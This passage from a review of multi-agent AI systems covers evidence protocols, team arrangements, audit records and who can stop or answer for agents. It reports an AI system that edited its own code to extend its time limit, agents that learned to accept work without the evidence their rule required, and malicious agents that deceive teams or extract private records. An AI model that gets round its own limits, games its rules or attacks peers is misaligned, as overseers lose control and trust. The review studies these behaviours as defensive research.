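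These are single cases, and Shekkizhar and colleagues didn't run the same tasks with and without the checks. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) tests this more directly. It proposes a protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages, that attaches evidence to each claim. A service called the signer, which the agent can't control, records the agent's actions in a log that nobody can rewrite unnoticed. For example, when the agent writes that the tests passed, its message includes the signed log entry. The receiver's software checks the entry and marks the claim as proven, unproven or failed. It never marks a claim as proven if the only evidence is the agent's own report.

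Ghosh tested the Proof-Carrying Messages protocol on 926 messages, 712 of which contained a lie. Agent2Agent, a common protocol for messages between agents, can establish who sent a message but not whether its contents are true, and a receiver using it alone accepted all 712. Simplified versions of six existing protocols accepted between 504 and 712. Proof-Carrying Messages accepted ten, rejected 626 and let the other 76 through with a warning that a claim was unproven. A receiving agent might ignore that warning, so it would be safer for a program to hold back any action that depends on an unproven claim.

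In all ten accepted lies, the sender cited tests that had passed on an earlier version of the code but failed after someone changed it. The shop's release team similarly relied on a tester's approval of an older version. The protocol requires trusting whoever runs the signer. If the hosting company runs its own, a dishonest company could sign false records. Ghosh designed both the protocol and the lies, so an outside attacker might find others that get through.

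A single proven claim doesn't show that a whole chain of work was sound. *A2A-CaseVerify* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) describes a program that checks whether a complete, correctly ordered set of records supports the final claim in a job shared by several organisations. The program checks stored records after the job is done, so it is more useful for settling disputes than for preventing harm.

### Teaching agents to ask for evidence

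Protocols can't cover every claim, so it would help if agents were more sceptical. They seem able to recognise bad advice but often follow it anyway. In *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026), six recent models had to find a safe download, choose a second-hand bargain or pick a code repair while another model advised them. The models succeeded about 70% of the time without advice, and malicious advice lowered this by an average of 41 percentage points. Yet when the models were asked to rate the advised action from −1 to 1, their ratings averaged −0.47 for malicious advice and 0.54 for good advice.

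A warning that the advice might be manipulative recovered 18 of the lost points on average, but almost none on the code repairs. A more elaborate method recovered 36. It asks the model three separate questions: which action the adviser recommends, how good that action is, and what the model would do without advice. The model doesn't see the adviser's arguments when it answers the last two. The method follows the advice only if the adviser's trust score is higher than the model's estimated success rate without advice.

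With this method, the model mostly ignores the adviser. Trust starts at 0.5, and after one favourable rating v it rises to 0.5 + 0.25v². If the model succeeds 70% of the time alone, v has to exceed 0.89 before the model takes the advice, and two of the three kinds of task involve only one decision. This protects the model from a liar but wastes an honest adviser's help. When the advice was good, the method lowered success by 17 points and the simple warning lowered it by 16. On these figures, the method is worth using if more than about a third of the advice is malicious, while the threshold for the warning is nearly half. These thresholds are rough because the results come from only 24 tasks.

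*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) found similarly partial gains in a simulated used-car market where one dishonest principal sold bad cars under several names. Prompting buyers to compare each car's price, description and seller reputation cut the fraudulent sellers' share of revenue by about 30%. Training raised a small model's rate of detecting these sellers from 88% to 92%, although the model faced more of them as training went on.

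Training had a much larger effect when it rewarded agents for demanding evidence. In *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026), two agents each completed a task and then judged the other's work, ten times in a row. The rule was to accept the work only after receiving a complete log of how the other agent had done it. In the main test, the log was too long to send, so under the rule the agents had to reject the work.

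The agents learned from ordinary feedback to break this rule. They earned ten points for each verdict that matched the quality of the work. The work was correct 87% of the time, so accepting it blindly earned an average of 8.7 points per verdict, while following the rule earned 1.3. None of the agents accepted work without the log in the first round, but over the ten rounds they did so in 72.5% of verdicts. The incentive to accept blindly grows as the other agent's work gets better.

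Luo and colleagues trained the model with a different reward. An agent with the full log earned 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. An agent without it earned 0 for rejecting the work and −1 for accepting it, even if the work later proved correct. After fewer than 200 practice games, the agents accepted work without the log in 5.5% of verdicts, and in 8.5% when their partner was untrained. When the log was short enough to send and arrived complete, they still accepted the work 92% of the time, as often as before, so they hadn't simply learned to refuse everything.

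A sceptical agent still needs a way to get evidence. In the main test, the trained agents turned down nearly all the work, including the 87% that was correct. Luo and colleagues also tested only pairs of agents that shared a reward, so neither had a reason to forge its log, whereas an agent for a rival company might. They note that real use would require evidence that agents can't alter, such as signed records from their tools. With such training, the shop's tester might learn not to accept a "yes" from the hosting agent without evidence. It would then need a signed record of the folder's setting, or it could try to open an invoice from outside without logging in.

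## How central and decentralised teams compare in accuracy and cost

The online shop could appoint an orchestrator for its own release team, but the hosting company is unlikely to take orders from it. The orchestrator might notice that the tester and the security reviewer had approved different versions of the invoice code, but it might also misread both reports and give every agent the wrong instructions.

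### The same tasks under five arrangements

Kim and colleagues ran the largest controlled comparison of these arrangements. They tested single agents and independent, central, decentralised and hybrid teams on six benchmarks, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In total, they covered 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. Teams normally had three agents, plus an orchestrator if the arrangement required one. Prompts and tools were the same throughout, and attempts averaged about 4,800 reasoning tokens.

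The table gives the share of tasks solved on five of the benchmarks. The figures in brackets are changes relative to a single agent.

| Task | Single agent | Central team | Decentralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (+80.8%) | 60.9% (+74.5%) |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | 31.9% (+0.2%) | 34.7% (+9.2%) |
| Workplace tools | 62.9% | 62.1% (−1.2%) | 66.4% (+5.6%) |
| Sequential planning | 56.8% | 28.2% (−50.3%) | 33.2% (−41.5%) |
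| Repairing software | 52.2% | 50.6% (−3.1%) | 49.4% (−5.4%) |

On the sixth benchmark, a set of command-line tasks, a central team solved 27.8% and a single agent 34.4%.

Scores depended far more on the task than on whether the team had a manager. Using a central team instead of a single agent raised the score by 28 points on financial analysis and lowered it by 29 on planning. Central and decentralised teams never differed by more than five points in the table, and each kind led on some tasks.

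The records of individual runs suggest why. A question about a merger is easy to divide, so one agent can read the regulatory news while a second searches company filings and a third looks at the effect on operations. The planning tasks came from Minecraft, where a single agent could make a stone wall by looking up the recipe, placing six blocks and crafting the item. A central team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the crafting job was necessary, and the messages used up effort that the agents needed for the task.

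The comparison with single agents may favour the teams, because the study's settings allowed a single agent at most ten steps per task, while three peers could take 27 between them. Some of the gain on financial analysis may therefore come from extra steps. Central and decentralised teams are easier to compare with each other, because they took almost the same number of turns on average. The software and command-line benchmarks are weak evidence either way, since each model attempted only 20 tasks per benchmark.

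Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. They call this their most robust finding, but their strictest statistical test doesn't support the claim that extra agents help less on tasks where single agents do well. The test supports only the unsurprising result that teams score higher on tasks where single agents score higher. The 45% rule did fit 15 of 16 pairs of models and benchmarks on the software and command-line tasks, but on workplace tools, decentralised teams improved on single agents that already solved 63%. The threshold is a reasonable first guess, and an organisation with a few dozen past tasks could test it directly.

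The researchers also fitted a formula that predicts performance from properties of the model, the task and the team. It picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations they had held back. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) objects that the formula describes the data without explaining how teams work, and that it doesn't separate the size of a task from the arrangement. The formula also did badly at choosing an arrangement for newer models. It predicted that hybrid teams would do best on web browsing with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, and was wrong each time. Central and decentralised teams tied at 48% with GPT-5.2. Decentralised teams led by 50% to 44% with Gemini 3.0 Pro, while central teams led by 48% to 40% with Gemini 3.0 Flash. A general ranking of central and decentralised teams isn't much use when the better one can differ between two models from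 the same company on the same task.

### What the error factors measure

The study also gives each arrangement an "error amplification" factor, which is 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised ones, 5.1 for hybrids and 4.4 for central ones. These factors seem to strongly favour a hub, but 17.2 cannot mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often as a single agent. Single agents failed about 53% of the tasks on average, so no team could fail even twice as often.

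These trace-level factors estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in each run's record. The task-level factor is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. Kim and colleagues put it at only about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates imply even smaller differences, with factors of 1.18 for independent teams, 1.01 for central ones and 0.98 for decentralised ones.

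The trace-level factor also didn't predict team performance once the researchers controlled for their other measures, such as efficiency and the number of turns. It had some predictive value only in combination with the single agent's success rate. Each arrangement's factor was fixed across all six benchmarks, so it can't explain why a hub did better on financial analysis but not on web browsing.

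The agents in an independent team don't check each other, so the figure of 17.2 isn't evidence about mutual checking. The relevant comparison is between 7.8 and 4.4, which suggests that peers waste more work through misunderstandings than a team with a hub does.

A breakdown of the errors is more informative about checking.

| Kind of error | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Central |
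|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Accumulated numerical error | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Leaving out earlier information | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| Failed coordination | None | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

Peer agents that read each other's work removed most of the errors that an orchestrator removed. The orchestrator was slightly better at spotting contradictions and omissions, probably because it received every worker's report and had to combine them. Neither arrangement reduced numerical errors much.

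### A simple model of a hub that checks

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, gives a simple model of what a checking hub adds. Suppose n workers each do a separate part of a task, each part is wrong with probability p, and a single uncorrected error spoils the result. If the errors are independent and nobody checks, the team fails with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Now add a hub that catches and corrects a share d of the errors. Each part is then wrong with probability p(1 − d), and the team fails with probability

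1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

In Banu's example, three agents each write part of a software change, and each is wrong 10% of the time. Without a check, the change is faulty 27.1% of the time. With a central reviewer that catches half the errors, it is faulty 14.3% of the time. Dividing these rates by one agent's 10% error rate gives amplification factors of 2.71 and 1.43. When errors are rare, these factors are close to n and n(1 − d), where n is the number of agents and d is the share of errors the reviewer catches. The reviewer therefore divides the risk by about 1/(1 − d).

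The scaling study's figures don't give a value for d. The ratio of 17.2 to 4.4 is about 3.9, which would mean that the orchestrators caught roughly 74% of errors, but these trace-level factors measure extra work, while the model concerns the chance of failure. In the model, three workers can never have a factor above 3, so a factor of 17.2 would take at least 18 of them. Banu says that the study's figures support only the ordering of the two arrangements and aren't estimates of d or n. Even that reads too much into them, because Banu treats them as ratios of failure rates.

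The task-level results don't fit the model either. Single agents failed 53% of the time. At that rate, the model predicts that three unchecked workers would fail 90% of the time, but the independent teams failed 63% of the time. The agents in those teams were not each responsible for a separate part that had to be right. The study's published figures don't give a usable value of d, so a team that wants one would have to plant known errors and count how many its hub catches.

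The model is still useful for thinking about mutual checking because it doesn't require the checker to be in charge. If two peers each catch 30% of a colleague's errors independently, together they catch 1 − 0.7² = 51%, slightly more than the reviewer in Banu's example. The figure would be lower if the peers tended to miss the same errors, but a single orchestrator also misses errors and has no second reader to catch them.

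Banu's hub also never makes mistakes of its own. Suppose instead that it spoils a sound result with probability h, for instance by dropping a requirement when it combines the parts. The three-worker team then fails with probability 1 − (1 − h) × 0.95³. At h = 15%, this is about 27%, the same as with no hub. So a hub that catches half of all errors lowers the failure rate only if it spoils fewer than about one sound result in seven.

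### Adding a manager to a shared log

Chakraborty, Shekhar and colleagues (2026), in *Dealog*, tested the effect of adding a controlling model to a decentralised team while keeping everything else the same. Their system, DeALOG, answers questions whose evidence is spread over text, tables and images. One agent reads the tables, another reads the text, and a third reads descriptions of the images. A fourth drafts the answer and a fifth verifies it. The agents communicate only through a shared log, which each of them can add to and read in full.

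In the version without a manager, an ordinary program runs the agents in a fixed order, without reading the question or planning the answer. If the verifier objects to the draft, the other agents get one more round. In the version with a manager, a language model reads the log in every round and chooses which agent acts next.

The researchers then corrupted up to 30% of the evidence by altering numbers, swapping rows in tables and deleting items. Both versions used the same small model and received the same corrupted evidence.

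| Evidence corrupted | Correct with the fixed order | Correct with a controlling model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 76% |
| 10% | 77% | 73% |
| 20% | 75% | 69% |
| 30% | 73% | 64% |

The manager made little difference when the evidence was clean. At 30% corruption, the version with the manager lost 15.8% of its original score and the version without one lost 6.4%. The manager also raised token use by 41% and the time per question from 0.95 to 1.27 seconds. Chakraborty and colleagues explain that false entries can lead a controller that reads them to make bad choices, but can't mislead a program that never reads them.

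To find the source of this robustness, they removed one feature at a time and tested the system on a different set of questions. With 30% of the evidence corrupted, the full system lost 12.7 points. It lost 17.9 when agents could no longer see all the evidence, and 15.6 without the verifier's safeguard, which restores the earlier answer when a correction fails. Most of the benefit therefore came from every agent rereading all the evidence. In one example, the table agent posted a corrupted figure, but the text agent had independently found the correct one, and the agent that drafted the answer could see both.

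The verifier caught only 9% of the corruptions when a tenth of the evidence was corrupted and 31% when three-tenths was, and it repaired almost none at the higher level. It found 88% of errors in arithmetic and units but only 17% of misread images and scanned text. When a wrong description of a chart was the only evidence, no other entry contradicted it, so the wrong answer went through with its source clearly recorded.

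The full system lost more in other tests than the headline figure of 6.4%. On the questions used to test separate features, its score fell by 12.7 points from 80.1, or about 16%. It also lost 16% on a second benchmark, about tables and text in financial reports, where two shared-memory systems with controlling models lost 19% and 22%. The full system had an advantage in each comparison, but sometimes a small one. The models had only seven or eight billion parameters, and a stronger manager might recognise more of the false entries.

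DeALOG has central parts too. One program decides whose turn it is, and one agent writes every answer. The experiment supports keeping the controlling part simple, so that false information is less likely to mislead it.

### Messages, tokens and delay

Coordination was expensive in both kinds of team that Kim and colleagues tested. A single agent took 7.2 turns per task on average.

| | Decentralised | Central | Hybrid |
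|---|---|---|---|
| Average turns per task | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |
| Increase over a single agent | 263% | 285% | 515% |
| Messages per turn | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Successes per 1,000 tokens | 23.9 | 21.5 | 13.6 |

The study sometimes describes the 263% and 285% as extra tokens or messages, but the arithmetic shows they are extra turns. Multiplying turns by messages per turn gives about 11 messages per task for all three arrangements. A single agent achieved 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens, so the teams used about three times as many tokens per success, or five times for hybrids. That is hard to reconcile with equal token budgets unless the budgets excluded some of the tokens used for coordination.

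Central and decentralised teams may have nearly tied because the teams were small. With three agents, a round takes six messages whether each peer writes to the other two or an orchestrator instructs each worker and receives a report. As a team grows, the number of channels between peers increases much faster than the number between an orchestrator and its workers, so a central team should need relatively fewer messages, provided that the orchestrator can process all the reports. Kim and colleagues extrapolate from the averages for their small teams that a task would take about 69 turns with six agents and 157 with ten.

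A shared record can avoid the problem if agents don't read all of it. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes ScaleMAS, in which agents publish what they find to a common datastore and nobody assigns them jobs. Its performance kept improving up to 128 agents, while the systems it was compared with gained little or got worse as they grew. The study attributes this to the other systems' unlimited reading. In DeALOG, however, reading everything was the main source of robustness. Five agents can practically reread their whole log, but a much larger team has to choose what each agent reads, and may lose some robustness as a result.

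Delay depends mostly on how many steps have to wait for earlier ones. In Banu's example, one agent needs 24 minutes to do three eight-minute reviews. Three agents working at once need ten, including two minutes to assign the reviews and combine the results. A decentralised team can save the same time if its members already know their jobs, as the shop's tester and security reviewer do. In DeALOG, running agents in parallel cut the time per question from 0.95 to 0.68 seconds without lowering accuracy.

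When each step needs the result of the one before, extra agents only add handoffs. Banu considers a repair in which an agent interprets a failed test, finds the cause and writes the fix, using 100 tokens for each step. Splitting this work among three agents adds two handoffs. If each handoff takes 25 tokens to send and another 20 for the receiver to reconstruct the context, the total rises from 300 tokens to 390. The numbers are invented, but the added overhead fits the poor results on sequential planning.

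A central agent can also delay the whole team, as Cursor found when hundreds of workers had to wait for one integrator. Debate among peers has delays too, because a round can't finish until the slowest agent has answered.

### When the hub fails

An orchestrator's mistake can affect every agent at once. *DynaHMRC* (2026), a study of robot teams that plan with language models, describes a case where a central planner misjudged a task's progress. All the robots stopped working, and the team was slow to recover an object it had missed. Errors also peaked quickly in the hub teams that Xie and colleagues modelled, and built up more slowly among peers.

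Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, traced failures in four centrally managed systems, which did research, programming, web navigation and document search. Workers were responsible for only 32.4% of the failures, and the orchestrator for most of the rest. The researchers think orchestrators lose their way as their history grows. To study this, they measured how uncertain an orchestrator was about which agent to call next, and described that uncertainty over time t with the curve

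H(t) = A e^(−γt) sin(ωt + φ) + β ln(t + 1) + H₀

The first term is an oscillation that fades as the orchestrator works out the task. The second grows with the accumulated history, and β measures how poorly a given model handles that history. H₀ is the uncertainty that remains regardless of the task. The curve has six adjustable parameters and each run lasted at most 20 steps, so a good fit is weak evidence for the physical theory behind it. A more practical finding is that models built for long reasoning often did well on separate tasks but badly as orchestrators, because their own reasoning cluttered the history.

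The count of failures doesn't show that those systems would have done better without an orchestrator. An agent that makes most of the decisions will also make most of the fatal mistakes, and a team of equals would still have to make those decisions. Kim and colleagues found signs that the workers matter more than the orchestrator. When they combined a strong and a weak model from the same company, central teams did slightly better with the strong model as the workers than as the orchestrator. Claude teams, for example, scored 42% with the strong model as the workers and 37% with it as the orchestrator.

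Older evidence favours a hierarchy when some agents are faulty. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), hierarchical teams lost 5.5 points of accuracy, flat teams lost 10.5 and one-way chains lost 23.7. The models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are long out of date, but the explanation may still hold. The top agent received several versions of the answer from agents that had done the same work, so it could reject a bad one.

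*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), a much larger experiment, suggests the opposite. In more than 29,000 trials where messages between agents were lost, delayed or damaged, flat teams still completed 53.0% of the tasks, compared with 3.2% for hierarchical teams and 3.3% for sequential ones.

Almost all of this advantage came from faults at one point, where an agent passes its evidence to the agent that verifies it or makes the decision. When the evidence failed to arrive, the success rate of flat teams was about 67 percentage points higher than that of the others. When it arrived corrupted, the difference was about 42 points. For faults in requests for work or in the results that tools returned, the difference was less than one point. Unlike the others, the flat team usually had a second route for evidence to reach the deciding agent. Zhou and colleagues also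 found that extra protection for evidence stopped working when the same fault affected every route.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the agent at the top saw several versions of the answer in the 2024 study but depended on one route for its evidence in Zhou and colleagues' hierarchy. The same difference explains much of DeALOG's robustness. A team is protected when whoever makes the decision receives the evidence from more than one independent source, which is possible in both central and decentralised teams. Switching to a flat team rescued between 19% and 27% of the failed runs that Zhou and colleagues compared, while switching the model rescued less than 5%.

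Zhou and colleagues damaged messages but not agents, so their results don't show what happens if the orchestrator itself stops working. ScaleMAS comes closer to testing the loss of a member. When one of its agents failed at every step, the group lost only what that agent would have contributed, since no other agent was waiting for it. Agents could also leave and return, picking up the group's progress from the datastore. Every agent needs that datastore, so a team without an orchestrator can still have a single point of failure, although a datastore is much easier to copy and restart than an orchestrator's half-finished plan.

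### Choosing an arrangement

A single agent is the sensible starting point for work in which each step depends on the last, because splitting such work among agents lowered the performance of every kind of team on the planning benchmark.

A central team suits work that divides into separate parts but must produce one consistent result, such as a financial report. The orchestrator is worth using if it can find errors by comparing the parts and rarely introduces its own. It also becomes more worthwhile as the number of agents grows.

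A decentralised team suits searches in which any agent may find something useful, and work where messages or sources are unreliable. It is also better for mixing models. In a small set of web browsing trials, Kim and colleagues found that central teams with mixed models scored 12.6 points lower on average than central teams using only the stronger model. Mixed decentralised teams scored two points higher, though mainly because of their stronger member. Developers who want reviewers that miss different errors have some reason to let them work as peers.

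Combining the two arrangements doesn't always work better. In the scaling study, hybrid teams took the most turns, and their rate of errors from failed coordination was 12.4%, about four times the rate in decentralised teams.

A hybrid team can do better by dividing authority between a lead agent and workers. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues, 2026) describes a team in which a lead and four workers share a chart of tasks and their dependencies. Workers can add tasks they discover, claim any task that is ready and mark their own as finished. Only the lead can assign a task to another agent, take one back from a stalled worker or order an extra check. The lead sees the chart and the workers' messages but not their full histories, so it has less to read.

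The researchers compared this design, called LATTE, with other teams of five on data analysis, debugging and extending a program, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. LATTE scored 80% on average, decentralised teams 74% and teams under a conventional leader 70%. Each figure has a margin of error of four or five points, so the difference between LATTE and the decentralised teams could be due to chance. The difference in token cost is clearer. On a common scale, LATTE's token cost was 47.5%, compared with 86.9% for a version whose plan the agents couldn't change. The decentralised and conventionally led teams had higher token costs than either.

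The shop could divide authority the same way. The tester and the reviewer would pick up changes as they arrived and write to each other directly, while a coordinator kept the list of open changes and matched each approval to a version. If the coordinator failed, the others could finish the checks they had claimed and start any that were ready. But in a design like LATTE, only the coordinator could take a check back from a stalled tester.

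## Who can stop, audit and answer for a system with no centre

Suppose the online shop learns that strangers are downloading its customers' invoices. It needs to stop the release agent from installing anything else, find out how the flaw got through, and tell its customers who is responsible. A team's accuracy score doesn't measure how well the shop can do any of this. An orchestrator gives the shop one place to send instructions and one record to read. A team of peers has neither by default, and if the hosting company's agent is involved, part of the system is outside the shop's control.

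### Stopping work that has already spread

Peers can refuse to take part in an action. If the tester withholds its approval, the release agent installs nothing. Stopping work that others have already started is harder. The author may have asked another agent to rewrite the download page, and the tester can't stop that agent and may have no record of it. An orchestrator can stop it, if the orchestrator still works and has kept track of every task it assigned.

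The team could give every member the power to halt everything. This helps when only one agent notices a danger, but it lets one malicious agent block all work and multiplies false alarms. If each of ten agents wrongly calls a halt on 1% of days, independently of the others, the team will stop needlessly on almost 10% of days. Requiring two agents to agree cuts this to about 0.4%, but then an agent can't stop anything if it is the only one to see a real danger.

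A person with the authority to stop the agents can act even if no agent notices the problem. Agents with the same blind spot will all carry on, but a person who has heard a customer's complaint can halt them without persuading them first. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, believes that companies will need to treat agents more like employees and give them identities, sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can reach) and policies on how they operate, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Says AI Agents Should Be Managed Like Employees*. Such a policy could name the person who may halt each agent.

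A stop order also has to reach work that an agent has passed on to others. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind proposal for governing large networks of agents, calls for a system that tracks every delegated task, so that an overseer who stops one agent can also stop the work it delegated. It also calls for a safe way to resume after a false alarm.

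The agents must not be able to change the stop control. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, describes the company Sakana AI's test of a system that runs scientific experiments. When some experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster, as it should have.

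The shop could keep its control out of the agents' reach by cancelling the release agent's password for the live servers. This works as well for a team of peers as for a managed one, because the shop owns the servers and no agent has to obey an order. The shop can't do the same to the hosting company's agent. It can only cut its own connection, which may leave the invoice folder public.

A stop control is also of little use to someone who can't tell when to use it. Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they understand the system's limits, can see enough of what it is doing and have real control over it. In the systems they observed, developers mostly supplied ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and approval prompts, but neglected the knowledge and visibility that would make them useful. The problem remains even with better agents, because users pay less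 attention to a system that is nearly always right.

Agents can also do a lot of damage before a person reacts. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose automatic circuit breakers, which respond to signs such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents. A mild response would slow down particular agents or charge them more for each action, and the most severe would pause all non-essential work until someone had examined the problem. Tomašev and colleagues recommend keeping the thresholds secret because agents might learn to stay just below a known one. Someone outside a team of equal agents therefore has to set the thresholds and keep them secret.

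### Reconstructing what happened

A log that holds every message can still be hard to use. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents, one of them an orchestrator, that was asked about the birthplaces of American presidents and had to name two cities. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

A log can be essential for finding mistakes even when the answer looks right. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then for the group, but it used one fly's speed for the whole group. By luck, that speed was close to the group's average, so the answer passed the test, and only a review of the agent's working revealed the mistake.

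When several agents share a task, as in a team of peers, the information about what happened and why may be split among them, with no complete record anywhere. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, lists this among the conditions that make failures more likely.

Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026), in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, designed a shared record for agents that have separate operators and solve a task in steps. Each agent does the part it can, then chooses another agent to do the rest, so no agent sees the whole plan.

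The researchers first measured how much harm one malicious agent could do in a team of four. Each task depended on facts scattered among the agents, and honest teams running on gpt-6.1-sol solved 91% of them. When the work reached a malicious agent that wanted to cause a wrong answer, its attacks succeeded 43% to 100% of the time, depending on the method. The work reached that agent in about 70% of runs, so the most effective attacks would spoil about that share of the tasks the team would otherwise have solved. Other attacks increased the amount of text the agents had to read to as much as 7.7 times the normal level, or the running time to as much as 3.2 times. The most successful attempt to extract private information obtained 94% of another agent's relevant records of past tasks.

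### A record that agents can't quietly alter

To build the record, each agent adds a signed message and sends the whole record to the next agent. The message at step i, written mᵢ, contains the work done, the work remaining, the sender, the receiver and the time. It also repeats the user's deadline and list of permitted agents. Finally, it includes

H(mᵢ₋₁)

where H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing even one character of the text changes the fingerprint. The sender signs the fingerprint of its own message with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key.

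Suppose the tester writes "failed" at step 2 and a later agent changes it to "passed". The altered message no longer matches the tester's signature or the fingerprint in step 3, so the next agent to check the record will reject it. An agent might instead sign two different versions of the same step and send them to different agents. The record can't prevent this, but if both versions reach an auditor, the two signatures prove that the agent cheated.

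Peers can make these checks themselves. Four of the 13 kinds of attack broke the rules of the record, and the receiving agents caught them in every run, while the task was still under way. But such a check leaves both the sender and the receiver under suspicion, because either could be lying about what passed between them. The three participants in Lamport and colleagues' paper faced the same problem. If a task never comes back, suspicion again falls on two agents, the last one known to have passed it on and the one that should have received it.

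The other nine kinds of attack followed the rules, since a false answer can carry a valid signature. To trace these, Laws and colleagues gave the finished record to an auditor, a language model that was given an attacker's possible aims and had to name the malicious agent. It named the right one about 97% of the time, but only 83% of the time when the attacker had passed a false intermediate result to another agent. Over all 13 kinds of attack, the agents flagged included the malicious one 98% of the time. Precision was only 83%, because some checks flagged an innocent agent as well as the malicious one. Signing and checking took milliseconds per task and each audit took about three seconds, while the task itself took about 45 seconds.

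These results don't show how often the auditor would accuse an innocent agent after an honest mistake. Its instructions said that exactly one agent was malicious and that it should name one even if none was obviously guilty. Honest teams got 9% of the tasks wrong, and an audit of any of those failures would have accused an innocent agent. Suppose an attack spoils one task in 20, the team gets 9% of the others wrong by honest mistake, and the user requests an audit of every wrong answer. Nearly two in three accusations would then be against an honest agent. The auditor needs to be allowed to blame nobody, and it needs to be tested on failures caused by honest mistakes.

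Laws and colleagues also assume that users are honest, that malicious agents don't work together, and that everyone can trust the auditor and the list of public keys. The record contains only what agents send one another, so a tester could still sign for tests it never ran. Ghosh's signed logs of agents' actions would help with this.

### Whether the auditor is a centre under another name

The auditor is a centre for the task of judging evidence. It judges every agent's part in the task and can ask each one for the records it holds, but its verdict matters only if others accept it. The system also relies on a shared list of keys, and on the user to set the deadline and choose which agents may take part.

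The auditor is a much weaker centre than an orchestrator, though. It assigns no work, so the agents can carry on if it fails. Its mistakes can't spread through the task, because it starts only after the task ends. It is also easy to replace or duplicate. Anyone with the record and the public keys can repeat the signature checks, and several auditors running on different models could judge the same record separately.

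An auditor this weak can't stop anything. By the time it names the malicious agent, the customer may already have the wrong answer, and someone else has to remove the agent from the list of permitted ones. An orchestrator could do all these jobs, but it would also be judging its own decisions. Zhu and colleagues traced most failures in their centrally managed systems to the orchestrator. The shop would do better to have an independent auditor even if it appoints an orchestrator.

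### Who answers for the result

An agent can't compensate a customer, and the threat of dismissal doesn't deter it. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that each agent have an identifiable party that answers for its actions, the business process it carries out and the limits on what it may do. This responsibility also has to cover any work the agent delegates. If an agent creates another agent, the new one should normally have only some of its creator's permissions, and somebody has to supervise it until it shuts down.

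The available controls depend on the rules that bind the agents together. Reid and colleagues distinguish three levels, shown here with examples from the shop.

| Rules the agents have in common | Basis for trust | Who can apply controls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | It knows where each agent came from | That organisation | The shop's release team |
| Several organisations accept a shared set of rules | The agreement, or a party that mediates | Each organisation for its own agents, and whoever runs the shared framework | The shop and the hosting company |
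| No common authority | Checks on each interaction, or none | Each organisation for its own agents, and voluntary collective action | The shop and an unknown customer's agent |

The shop has less power over the agents in each successive row of the table. It can stop any agent in its release team and read all the team's logs. With the hosting company, it can do only what their agreement provides for, so the agreement needs to specify who must halt an agent, how quickly, and which records the other side may see. The shop can refuse to deal with an unknown agent and keep its own record of what happened.

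An organisation can easily misjudge its level. The shop may design its invoice page for people and assume it governs every agent involved. If a customer then sends an AI agent to download the invoices, an agent the shop doesn't control has joined the system.

Reid and colleagues' framework shows who could act, but it doesn't measure how well the controls work. For some risks, they find that no existing organisation is in a position to act, and they leave policymakers to decide what governments should do.

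Even a perfect record may not identify a single agent at fault. The tester and the security reviewer each assumed the other had checked the storage folder, but neither had failed at its assigned job. Tomašev and colleagues suggest borrowing from company law, which holds a firm liable as a single body without requiring a court to find the employee at fault. This is simple for the release team because the shop owns all four agents. If the agents had different owners, the owners would first have to form some equivalent of a firm or agree in advance how to share the cost.

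Tomašev and colleagues also propose tying each agent's cryptographic identity to its legal owner and requiring a deposit before it takes on high-stakes work. The agent would lose the deposit if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. This gives owners a reason to supply careful agents, but owners of honest agents would lose deposits to false accusations if the overseer always blamed some agent.

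Without such arrangements, blame tends to fall on whoever was nearest the failure. Passi and Singh warn that users become "moral crumple zones", the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for people who are blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. An employee of the shop who clicks "approve" 200 times a day is in this position.

Passi and Singh recommend that the developers of agents and the organisations that use them share oversight. Organisations should decide in advance who can halt an agent, cancel its credentials, demand that it repeat its work or challenge its output, and give those people the time and training to do so. They should also make access to logs a condition of adopting a system, because a supplier may be unwilling to hand them over after an incident. These recommendations come from fieldwork in one laboratory that tests agents, and their effect hasn't been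 measured. They are still sensible precautions, since most take little effort compared with the harm an incident could do if nobody had the authority to stop it.

### Whether rival AIs could do the overseeing

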